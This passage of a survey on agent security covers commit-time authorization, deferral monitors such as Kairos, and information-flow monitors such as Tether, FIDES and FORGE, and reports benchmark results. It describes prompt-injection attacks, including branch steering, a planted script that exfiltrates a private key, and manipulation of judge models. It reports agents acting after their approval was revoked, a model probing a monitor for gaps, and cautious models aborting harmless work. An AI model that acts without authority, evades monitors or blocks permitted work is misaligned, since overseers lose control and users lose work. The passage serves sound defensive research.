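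Foerster and colleagues report that approving a plan once and then carrying it out keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without this restriction. At least one of five plans worked on 62 of these tasks (57%), while a single plan worked on 31 (28%). The 57% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five plans worked and undo the effects of the others, which is difficult if the plans send messages or spend money.

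Branches also weaken the case for human approval. Hardly anyone will carefully read 213 lines of code before each task, so a program would have to check most plans. An attacker can also influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. They placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The vision model identified it as real, so the agent clicked on it, as the plan required, and went to the attacker's site.

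Better models should help with planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with a version of CaMeL for teams of agents and found that it reduced the number of tasks completed, though the reduction tended to be smaller for stronger models and was modest for the strongest. The tests included no policies on arguments, which would have reduced the number further. But no model can base a plan on information that doesn't exist yet. For example, a programmer or agent that has just seen a test fail can't yet specify the edit that will fix it.

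For work like this, the user can approve limits instead of steps. The agent might be allowed to edit project files and run the tests, but not to release anything. Such an approval doesn't fix the order of actions or show their purpose, so it offers little more than rules on tool calls. But once the agent has found the fix, the release is predictable enough for a plan like the one above, with the exact commit filled in. By then the agent has read plenty of untrusted text, so the user or a policy has to check that plan as carefully as any other model output.

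## Should the decision fall when an action is proposed or when it takes effect?

Even a careful approval of a release plan can become invalid before the release happens, because the owner may withdraw it or the facts behind it may change while the agent is still building the package. A monitor can allow for this by deciding at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still prevent an effect. For a database change, that is the write itself, and for an email, it is when the message leaves for the recipient's server.

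A decision at the commit point can use current facts, and if the check and the effect form a single step, nothing can change between them. The decision can also take into account what the agent has done since proposing the action, which may reveal the action's purpose. But refusing an action when it is proposed saves the agent from building further steps on something that will never happen, and can stop a request before it discloses any information.

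Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives an example of what deciding when an action is proposed can miss. A team with a daily limit of 10 credits has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The monitor checks both requests while the total is still 9 and allows both, so the team ends the day at 11. Each check was correct when it ran. Because the transfers touch different accounts, a database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts would not detect the problem.

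Human review lengthens the gap between proposal and effect. Suppose one transfer goes to a reviewer while the total is 9, and another agent spends the last credit before the reviewer answers. The monitor can check the budget again when the approval arrives and refuse the transfer. It can instead reserve one credit during the review, which keeps the approval valid but leaves nothing for the other agent. Peng points out that locking everything until the reviewer answers would also be correct, but unrelated work would have to wait.

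### Five kinds of evidence for one effect

A budget is a single fact in a single database. The authority for an agent's action often depends on several services. An approval service records what the owner permitted, a ticket system knows the current version of a ticket, and the program that coordinates a group of agents knows whether it has cancelled a line of work. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, under which an effect may happen only if a complete and current justification for exactly that effect exists at the commit point. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence, shown here for an agent that wants to change the status of ticket 42:

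| Evidence | What it must establish at the commit point | Ticket 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The owner permitted this exact effect and has not withdrawn the permission | Approval 3 is live |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Everything that had to finish first has finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request about to run is the permitted one, with the same target, operation and content | The request sets the status of ticket 42, not ticket 99 |
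| Eligibility | The route by which the agent is acting is still open | This policy sets no such condition |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional.

Checking that each kind of evidence is current isn't enough, because the pieces may come from different approvals. Suppose the owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

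| Justification | Grant | Ticket version it assumes | Verdict at version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7 | Refuse: the ticket has changed |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8 | Refuse: the owner withdrew it |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Live | 8 | Each part passes, but nobody approved this |

A monitor that asks "is there a live grant?" and then "is there evidence for the current version?" gets two yeses and allows the change. The owner never gave a live approval for the ticket as it now stands. The difference lies in the order of two quantifiers. Commit-time authorization requires

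∃ *J* ∀ *k*: the evidence of kind *k* in justification *J* is valid now

whereas the faulty monitor checks only

∀ *k* ∃ *J*: the evidence of kind *k* in justification *J* is valid now

To enforce the stronger rule, each service signs its evidence together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the monitor rejects any set with mixed identifiers. Santos-Grueiro tried this with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. The monitor rejected the mixed evidence, but without the identifier check the write went through. So far this failure has appeared only in cases constructed to show it. The rule also lets a change go ahead if two people have each approved that exact change and one of them withdraws, because the other's approval is still complete.

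### Seventeen approvals that did not cover the effect

Shipped products have had simpler failures. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, public notices in which a vendor describes a flaw and its fix. Thirteen concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, two concern the code editor Cursor, and two concern Claude Code. In every case, the product produced an effect that its user's or operator's approval did not cover.

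In five of the 17 cases, something changed after the approval. One product let the agent run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In another case, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy. These are time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failures, and checking the right fact at execution would have caught them.

In the other 12, nothing had changed. The user approved a command on one machine and it ran on another, or approved a plugin at a fixed version and the product installed the newest one under the same name. Sometimes the screen had left out some of the command's arguments. Here the precision of the check matters more than its timing. An early check that compared the full effect could have caught many of these cases, but a late check that compared only the command's name would still have missed them. Most of the vendors' fixes run at execution,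 but each checks only one fact. The sample can't show how common such flaws are, since it includes only those that vendors found, fixed and described in enough detail.

Binding an approval to the exact call also has a limit. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that a call's recorded fields, such as its tool, arguments and session, can all match the approval while a program that the call starts does something those fields don't describe.

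### What agents do when permission disappears

A check at the commit point would rarely block anything if agents noticed that an approval had lapsed and stopped by themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models on 18 tasks, such as updating a ticket or a shared record. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool to look up the current status.

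The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority, when nothing outside the agent enforced the rule:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
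| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.)

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record, but Sonnet still completed 9 of these without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

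Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but Qwen often sent the write together with the preparatory step, before a notice could reach it. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and only GPT did so consistently, in 34 of 36 runs. A notice also can't help if the permission lapses after the model's last turn. In LangChain's approval flow, the model requests a write, a person approves it later, and the framework then runs it without calling the model again. In tests where the owner changed something during that pause, LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes. The commit-time check blocked all 28.

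A cautious model can also abort harmless actions. In a narrower experiment, the models saw an explicit flag when a required fact had lapsed and could only commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT committed only four, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones because the experiment did not allow it to recheck the facts.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. When the owner revoked it just before the first change, four of the five models still made the change in every run. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

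A refusal at the commit point doesn't have to end the task. In another test, agents fixed real software bugs and then published the result, while the owner revoked permission to publish to the production branch without telling them. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs where the release service checked only the state of the repository. When the service also checked the permission, all 12 attempts failed, and in 11 of those runs the agent published instead to a staging branch, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this fallback, so the result shows only that agents can follow an alternative they are given.

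### When the approval and the data belong to different services

Using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, Santos-Grueiro proved that a monitor of this design never lets an effect through without a valid justification. The proof is about a formal model, so it applies to a real system only if that system meets the model's conditions.

Issuers must not sign false statements, either deliberately or by mistake. If the approval service mistakenly signs a statement that approval 3 was given for version 8, the mixture in the ticket example becomes a valid justification. The policy must also list every relevant fact, because a check misses dangers that nobody has listed, as in the database tests by Zheng and colleagues.

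Tying an approval to too much information blocks useful work. In some LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the version number of the whole ticket. All five models sent two approved changes to the same ticket together. The first change raised the version number, so the monitor refused the second, even though the agent itself had caused the increase. Tying the approval only to the fields the approver relied on would avoid this, but somebody has to decide which fields those are.

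The hardest condition to meet is that the service must check and write in one atomic step, with no other way to make the change. A database can do this for its own data, but it can't stop a separate approval service from revoking a permission during the write. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup that consults such a service just before writing. In scripted cases where changes landed between the check and the write, 9.1% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.5% did.

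CommitGate, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built, handles this with a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use permit for the exact effect, valid for a short time, and the database uses up the permit in the same transaction as the write. This puts a limit on the gap without closing it. If the permit lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write happens at most

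τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the permit. A revocation during that interval comes too late. A shorter permit reduces the risk but may expire before the agent can use it. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, though at least 95% did once each worker had its own process. For a payment that an owner may need to stop at once, even a short permit may be unacceptable, and the two services would have to coordinate the write directly.

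CommitGate added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision and, on average, less than a millisecond to a full sequence of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures compare CommitGate with a simpler authorizer that used the same permits, so they measure the time added by the structured evidence. An operator who has no approval service today would add most of the full sequence's time, which is still little compared with the seconds a model may spend on each step.

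### Holding an effect until more is known

Commit-time authorization assumes that the monitor is set up to check the right facts, but sometimes the evidence needed for the decision doesn't exist yet. In an example from *Kairos*, an agent setting up a software project follows a guide from an outside source. One step in the guide is to add a script that will run before every code commit. Many legitimate projects have such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. But this script sends the user's private key to an attacker, which becomes clear only when it runs.

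Kairos therefore has three possible decisions: release, refuse or defer. The monitor applies them in this order:

1. If the operator has written a rule that forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that determine what the effect does, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source, and its data may go to that destination, the monitor releases it.
3. Otherwise, the monitor holds the effect and lets the agent carry on.

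In the example, the monitor holds the new script in a private copy of the project folder. The agent continues and makes a commit. The script then runs and tries to send the key, but the monitor refuses the request. A second decision-maker, a person or a judge model, then reviews the held script together with what it tried to do, and discards it.

The agent runs in a small virtual machine with the monitor outside it. Anything that leaves the machine has to go through the monitor as a file operation or network request, whether it came directly from a tool call or from a script several processes removed from one. This covers the kind of effect that Wang found call-level binding could not reach, but the monitor no longer has information about which tool the agent used or why.

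The monitor holds each type of effect differently. It stages file changes in a separate layer that only the agent can see, then merges the layer into the real folder or discards it. It stalls a network request that would change something elsewhere and gives the agent a stand-in reply, so the agent can continue as if the request had gone through. In both cases, the monitor works like the edit automata described earlier.

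Everything the agent does after that may depend on something that hasn't happened. The monitor groups these later effects with the held one and releases or discards them together. It must decide before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine. The prototype can hold only one group at a time, so another doubtful effect forces an immediate decision on the group already waiting.

Discarding a group restores the files but not the model's context, which Kairos can't edit because it works with unmodified agents. The context may still include a record of the agent sending a message that the monitor held and then discarded. Kairos therefore tells the agent which effects did not happen and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task.

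### Attack success and useful work under Kairos

The main test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the judge model. Kairos's own evaluation also included runs of Progent and CaMeL, two systems discussed earlier.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
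| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

Each configuration ran only once, so the small gain over the undefended agent when there were no attacks may be chance. The drop to 42.7% under strict refusal is much too large to be chance. Without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects directly, and the judge model released all but one of the rest. Strict refusal therefore lost half of the useful work by blocking a minority of effects that were almost all harmless.

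It is less clear how much of the benefit came from waiting, because the strict version removes both the delay and the judge model, and no version has the judge decide every doubtful effect immediately. Such a version might also have recovered much of the lost work. The developers note that no existing benchmark includes attacks made of steps that each look legitimate, which is where waiting for more evidence should help most. The planted script example explains the design well, but these experiments don't test it.

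AgentDojo also simulates its tools in memory, so the tests involved no virtual machine or real file operations. An adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy specified whether each tool's effects were reversible and which argument named the destination. A monitor that receives only file and network operations would have less information.

On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend on information the agent discovers along the way, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without attacks, it completed 51.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. CaMeL, which uses fixed plans, scored zero on the same benchmark. Under attack, however, Kairos completed only 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Repeated holds seem to explain this drop. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, while those that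 continued past two or more kept 62%. Long tasks would probably suffer more, since *Kairos* reports that each release covers only one effect, so the next use of the same untrusted value causes another hold.

Kairos adds moderate overhead. It used 17.7% more tokens without attacks and 33.6% more under attack, and the judge model used all the extra tokens. In separate measurements of the virtual machine, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

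### What the deciding model is trusted for

In Kairos, the virtual machine, its host and the monitor ensure that nothing leaves unless the monitor releases it and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside, even if the judge model makes mistakes. The model decides only on effects that the policy deferred, and it can't overturn a refusal. The monitor treats any answer from the model that it can't read as a refusal.

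Whether the monitor releases the right effects depends on the judge. The judge has to read some untrusted text to understand what the agent was doing, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. In a test where an attacking model rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised by the user. The attacking model knew only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew how Kairos was built might succeed more often.

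Firm rules limit the damage a mistaken judge can do. The benchmark policies contained no such rules, because the developers didn't want to block the known attacks by writing rules for them. In actual use, an operator could forbid the few effects that no task should need, such as deleting a repository's history, and let the judge decide the rest.

Kairos also releases all traffic to the company that provides the agent's model, because the agent can't run without it. The attack on Claude Cowork used this route. Kairos's description includes no check of which account receives the data, so Kairos would probably leave the same gap. Anthropic's fix would fit into Kairos's network proxy, though.

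### Effects that cannot wait

Holding an effect works only if the agent can continue without the effect's real result. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The agent needs real answers from the airline and the hotel, so the system makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded.

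The two treatments give different protection. Cancelling a reservation may incur a fee, and the hotel has already seen the customer's details. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* describes the outside world as the devices that "cannot roll back", and a hotel's booking system fits that description. *Cordon* (2026) presents another system of this kind, which guarantees rollback only for local state. The system delays outside effects until the commit point, and after that it can only record them or try to compensate for them.

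Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email step with 500 runs in which something went wrong and the message should not have gone out. Holding the message until the commit point stopped all 500, and all 500 valid messages in a matching set went out. Undoing the workflow afterwards let 400 of the invalid messages through, because an email cannot be unsent. But holding depends on the effect being labelled as irreversible. When the researchers labelled the email step wrongly, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out.

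When an agent has to produce several irreversible effects together, software in front of the services can't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. If the agent has to send a payment and an email, for example, the system must release one first, and the second may then fail. To prevent this, the services themselves would have to support a shared commit, in which each prepares its part and none acts until all are ready. Email servers and most web services don't offer that.

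Even reading can have an irreversible effect. A search query reveals to the search provider what the agent is looking for, whether or not the agent uses the answer. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that save time by sending likely queries before they know which ones they need. A question about the penalty for ending a lease early might trigger searches about eviction and personal loans. In 30 tasks, each run three times, a model that saw only the queries identified the user's hidden sensitive topic 97% of the time, compared with 44% when the agent sent only the queries it used. The figure stayed at 97% when the records were cleaned up afterwards, and also when the early calls were restricted to read-only tools. Answering the early queries from a local substitute reduced it to 42%.

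Kairos decides whether to allow a request for content before sending it, because the agent needs the answer and the request may carry secrets. The proposal and the commit point of such a request happen at almost the same time, so the monitor has to decide with the information it has by then.

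## How can a policy follow data through many steps?

A monitor can inspect a request's destination and contents before the request leaves the machine, but neither shows where the contents came from. By then the data may have passed through two temporary files, a script and the model itself. *Information flow control* attaches security labels to data and updates them at every step, so the monitor only has to read the label on the outgoing data.

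### Ordered labels and a test at the exit

The standard form of the method comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Labels have an order, and data may move from a lower label to a higher one but not back. Public data may flow into a confidential file, for example, but confidential data may not flow into a public one. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as each of them. If a program computes a value from items *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and sends it to a destination *b* with a fixed label, the monitor tests whether

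L(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(*a*ₙ) → L(*b*)

Here L gives an item's label, ⊕ joins labels, and → means "may flow to".

A label can also be a set of categories rather than a level on a single scale. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label lists the kinds of record that an item draws on. A summary of someone's medical and financial records may then go only into a file that admits both kinds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that name the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both. They also label data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. A monitor can then limit prompt injection by refusing any consequential action that depends on untrusted text.

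Some objects have a fixed label, while the labels of others change with their contents. In the inventory scenario, the outside site is always public, so the monitor has to check every upload. The status report's label can change, so the monitor can allow data to be copied into the report and raise its label.

### Labels on files, values and the model's context

A monitor can label files, single values such as the body of an email, or the agent's whole context, meaning everything the model has read during the run. A context label is hard to avoid because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used for a given output, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Denning describes an early 1970s system, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, that made the same assumption about ordinary programs. It joined the labels of everything a process had read and never lowered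 the result.

This soon restricts almost everything an agent does. Once the agent has read the inventory, its context is confidential, and so is every later message, file and search query, even those unrelated to the inventory. This is known as *label creep*. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on AgentDojo by giving an ordinary GPT-4o agent a context label and refusing consequential calls that the label ruled out. Without any attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

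Dividing the work among several agents reduces label creep, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using random tasks of 20 tool calls and no language model. As the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, fewer calls ran under the high label, and concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents reduced the number further. But the layouts that improved most linked many agents directly, and the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Some label creep remained even when data travelled only where the task required, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to lower labels.

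Finer labels reduce label creep but can be wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to label an agent's memory. A single label for the whole session is safe but restricts every item equally. Separate labels for each item keep the agent usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so that an item gets too low a label. AgentKernel uses separate labels despite this risk, with a list of permitted operations in the kernel to limit the damage.

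### The inventory scenario, command by command

Tether, a monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, labels both files and the agent's context. In their example, the inventory file starts as "sensitive" and all other files as "public".

| Command | What Tether infers | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | An upload of the report to GitHub | Allow, because the report is public | Public |
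| Copy the inventory over the report | A copy from the inventory to the report | Allow, because no rule forbids it | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | The same upload as before | Refuse, because the report is sensitive | Sensitive |

A copy replaces a file's contents, so it also replaces the label. If the agent then copied a clean template over the report, the report would be labeled public again and the policy would allow the upload.

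Tether runs each command in its disposable layer and infers these actions from the system calls. It keeps a list of the files each process has read and passes that list on when data move to another process. If a process has read one file and then writes another, Tether infers a copy. If the process has read several files before writing, Tether infers a concatenation and joins their labels. If the process prints something, Tether treats every file on the list as read by the agent, because the output enters the model's context.

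Tether treats each outgoing request as an upload of every file the process has read, and a local proxy holds the request until the policy check is complete. If the policy blocks a later action in the same command, Tether discards the file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

These rules can block a report that the user presumably wants to send. Suppose a script reads the inventory and prints "all servers passed". Tether then treats the agent as having read the inventory, so its context becomes sensitive, along with anything it writes from then on. A fuller version of the example policy also checks the context label before each upload, so the agent can't send the result, or even an unrelated public file, to the outside site. Somebody would have to lower a label first. Tether has no action for this yet, although Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

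### How well Tether separates attacks from ordinary work

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the attack runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its main job. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge model. They also tried giving the judge the text of Tether's policy.

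| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The judge model missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. However, much of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest, where auto mode stopped 35.3% of harmless runs by default. On LinuxArena, the judge model with Tether's policy blocked 98.6% of attacks and stopped 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 100% of attacks and stopped 5.0% of harmless runs.

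The 344 attacks include only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can currently handle only by blocking those channels. They also excluded attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena would require a language model to inspect the contents. The perfect score therefore doesn't measure how well Tether handles a large class of attacks.

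The false-alarm rate may also be optimistic. Sistla and colleagues developed the policy with a language model over several rounds, testing each version on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from connections to undeclared hosts. The researchers consider these refusals reasonable, and a later version could ask the user instead of refusing.

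The other 17 came from commands such as "grep -r", which searches every file in a folder. The search opens secret files even if nothing from them appears in the results. System calls don't show whether the agent saw any of the contents, so Tether treats them as seen and blocks later actions. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a rate of 4.7% would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

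Tether's verdicts also depend on correct inference. In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get past the monitor in ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which did not trace hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, none of the model's attempts succeeded.

### Hidden values in FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works inside the harness and reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. If part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the harness fills in the contents.

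Suppose a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails, receives a variable name, and requests a Slack message with that variable as its text. Since the model never reads the emails, an instruction planted in one of them can't change the tool or the recipient.

Other tasks require the agent to learn something from the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the agent has to know whether each email proposes one. FIDES can pass the emails to a quarantined model, as CaMeL does, and restrict the answer to yes or no. The label records this restriction along with the data's origin. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A second query puts the date and participants into another variable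 for the calendar tool. An attacker can still invent a meeting but can't make the agent do something unrelated.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without a policy. Hiding values reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the model could choose to open a variable. Adding the policy reduced the number to zero, although AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes that Costa and colleagues reclassified as failures after inspecting them. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

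| Task area | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, context label and policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same policy and 84% for the ordinary agent without the policy. Travel is the exception for two reasons. Hiding values brought little benefit because the policy allows many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 percentage points.

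The labels in this test were unusually favourable. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real operator can't know in advance which fields an attack will use, and would have to distrust more data. They also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, because few of the tasks needed it.

FIDES relies on knowing what each tool may read and write. This is feasible for an email tool, but a shell command could read or write almost any file. To track the copy in the inventory scenario, the harness would have to interpret the command or assume it might read or write any file.

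Some tools also read and send data in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. The context contains no confidential data before the call, so a monitor that checks only the current label allows it. The monitor has to check the label the context would have after the read.

### A graph of dependencies

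A monitor can record how events depend on one another and derive labels on demand, instead of attaching them in advance. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes one such monitor, FORGE, formerly called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. FORGE represents every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

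FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a logic language whose rules can refer to themselves. One rule marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and another does so if the event depends on a tainted one. Applied repeatedly, they follow influence through any number of steps. A similar pair tracks secrets, and a final rule blocks any external message that is both tainted and secret. The same graph can show whether an approval came from the right agent session, as in the drug-safety case.

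The graph doesn't prevent label creep by itself, because a model's message depends on everything in the model's context. FORGE's *provenance policy* addresses this by checking, for each action, whether the user requested its effect and whether the recipient or target in its arguments comes from an acceptable source. An agent that has read untrusted text can therefore still send a message the user asked for.

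The developers ran this policy and FIDES's policy in FORGE with a GPT-4o agent and compared them on AgentDojo. All four configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injection.

| Added defence | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Remove tools the task doesn't need | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
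| FIDES's policy | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy gives nearly the same protection as FIDES's policy and blocks much less work. This test probably overstates the difference between the two systems, though, because it used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, apparently without FIDES's hidden variables. Removing unneeded tools also remains attractive for low-stakes work, since the agent completed more tasks that way than under either policy.

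On τ²-bench's airline tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three frontier models from 74.7% to 81.5%. Its refusals led agents to correct mistakes, as did the gates that Reddy and colleagues tested. But FORGE can record only events that pass through the code it instruments. If a script copies a file or opens its own network connection, the graph may contain only the call that started the script. Tether would trace the copy, but it has less information about what the user asked for.

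### Paraphrases and choices

A policy that tracks only copied data will miss some of the ways data pass through an agent. Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that the model can also rewrite data, base a decision on them or store them in memory for a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected such flows substantially better than FIDES in 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. However, it analyses runs offline, so it can't stop the leaks it finds.

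A context label covers paraphrases because it is based on the assumption that everything the model has read influences everything it writes. A narrower label requires an estimate of what the model actually used. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed 50.0% of label creep for an agent based on Qwen3-8B but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. This may be a good trade where false alarms are a serious problem, but the label is no longer guaranteed to cover every source.

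Decisions are harder to track than text. Denning gives the example of a program that sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* starts at some other value, its final value reveals whether *a* was 0, even when the program skips the assignment. The scheduling assistant leaked information in the same way through its choice of slot. FIDES guarantees only that secret data don't flow directly into a public destination. Costa and colleagues note that preventing indirect leaks would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after a secret read. That rule is close to Schneider's "no send after a file read" and would block useful work in the same way.

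### Who may lower a label

If labels can only rise, an agent that has read something secret may never be able to finish its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established exceptions. *Declassification* permits the release of selected secret information, and *endorsement* lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Whoever grants these exceptions becomes part of the trusted base, because a mistaken exception defeats the policy.

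Kravchenko and colleagues proved that in their system, APPA, reading more data can never unblock a call that the context label forbids. The agent has to use a mechanism that the operator has registered in advance. For the inventory, there are three main options:

- **Approve one upload.** A person, a fixed rule or a judge model approves the exact call. The context label stays the same, so the next upload needs its own approval.
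- **Clean the data.** A trusted program removes the server names and gives the result a lower label. The program has to catch every name, including those in unexpected places.
- **Read in a separate branch.** A temporary copy of the conversation reads the inventory and can return only "passed" or "failed". The main conversation keeps its old label. The answer still has a label of its own, so sending it to the outside site may require approval.

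The branch suits this task best because the user can decide in advance that a pass or fail result may leave the company. It doesn't ensure that the result is true, since a manipulated branch can return "passed" for a failed check. In 1,320 guarded test episodes, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks. These results apply only to the policies they tested, not to every exception an operator might register.

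Limiting each answer to one bit also protects the data only if the agent can't keep asking questions. An agent that may release the answers to 128 yes-or-no questions could reveal a 128-bit encryption key, even though each answer alone reveals almost nothing. So the policy needs to fix the questions in advance or limit the total number of bits released.

Some systems let a language model decide what may be released. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model sees only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This should catch many paraphrases, but it would probably also block "all servers passed", because that is related to the inventory. *GIF* (2026) gives such a model estimates of how much each part of the input influenced the output. In both systems, a wrong answer from the model can release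 a secret.

*Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious. Language models can veto a release or refer it to someone else, but they can't authorise one. Each release covers one use of an exact payload, sent by a particular agent to a particular recipient, and specifies the versions of the source data. This prevents an agent from reusing the permission for other data, but nothing controls what the recipient does with the payload afterwards.

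### What a refusal reveals

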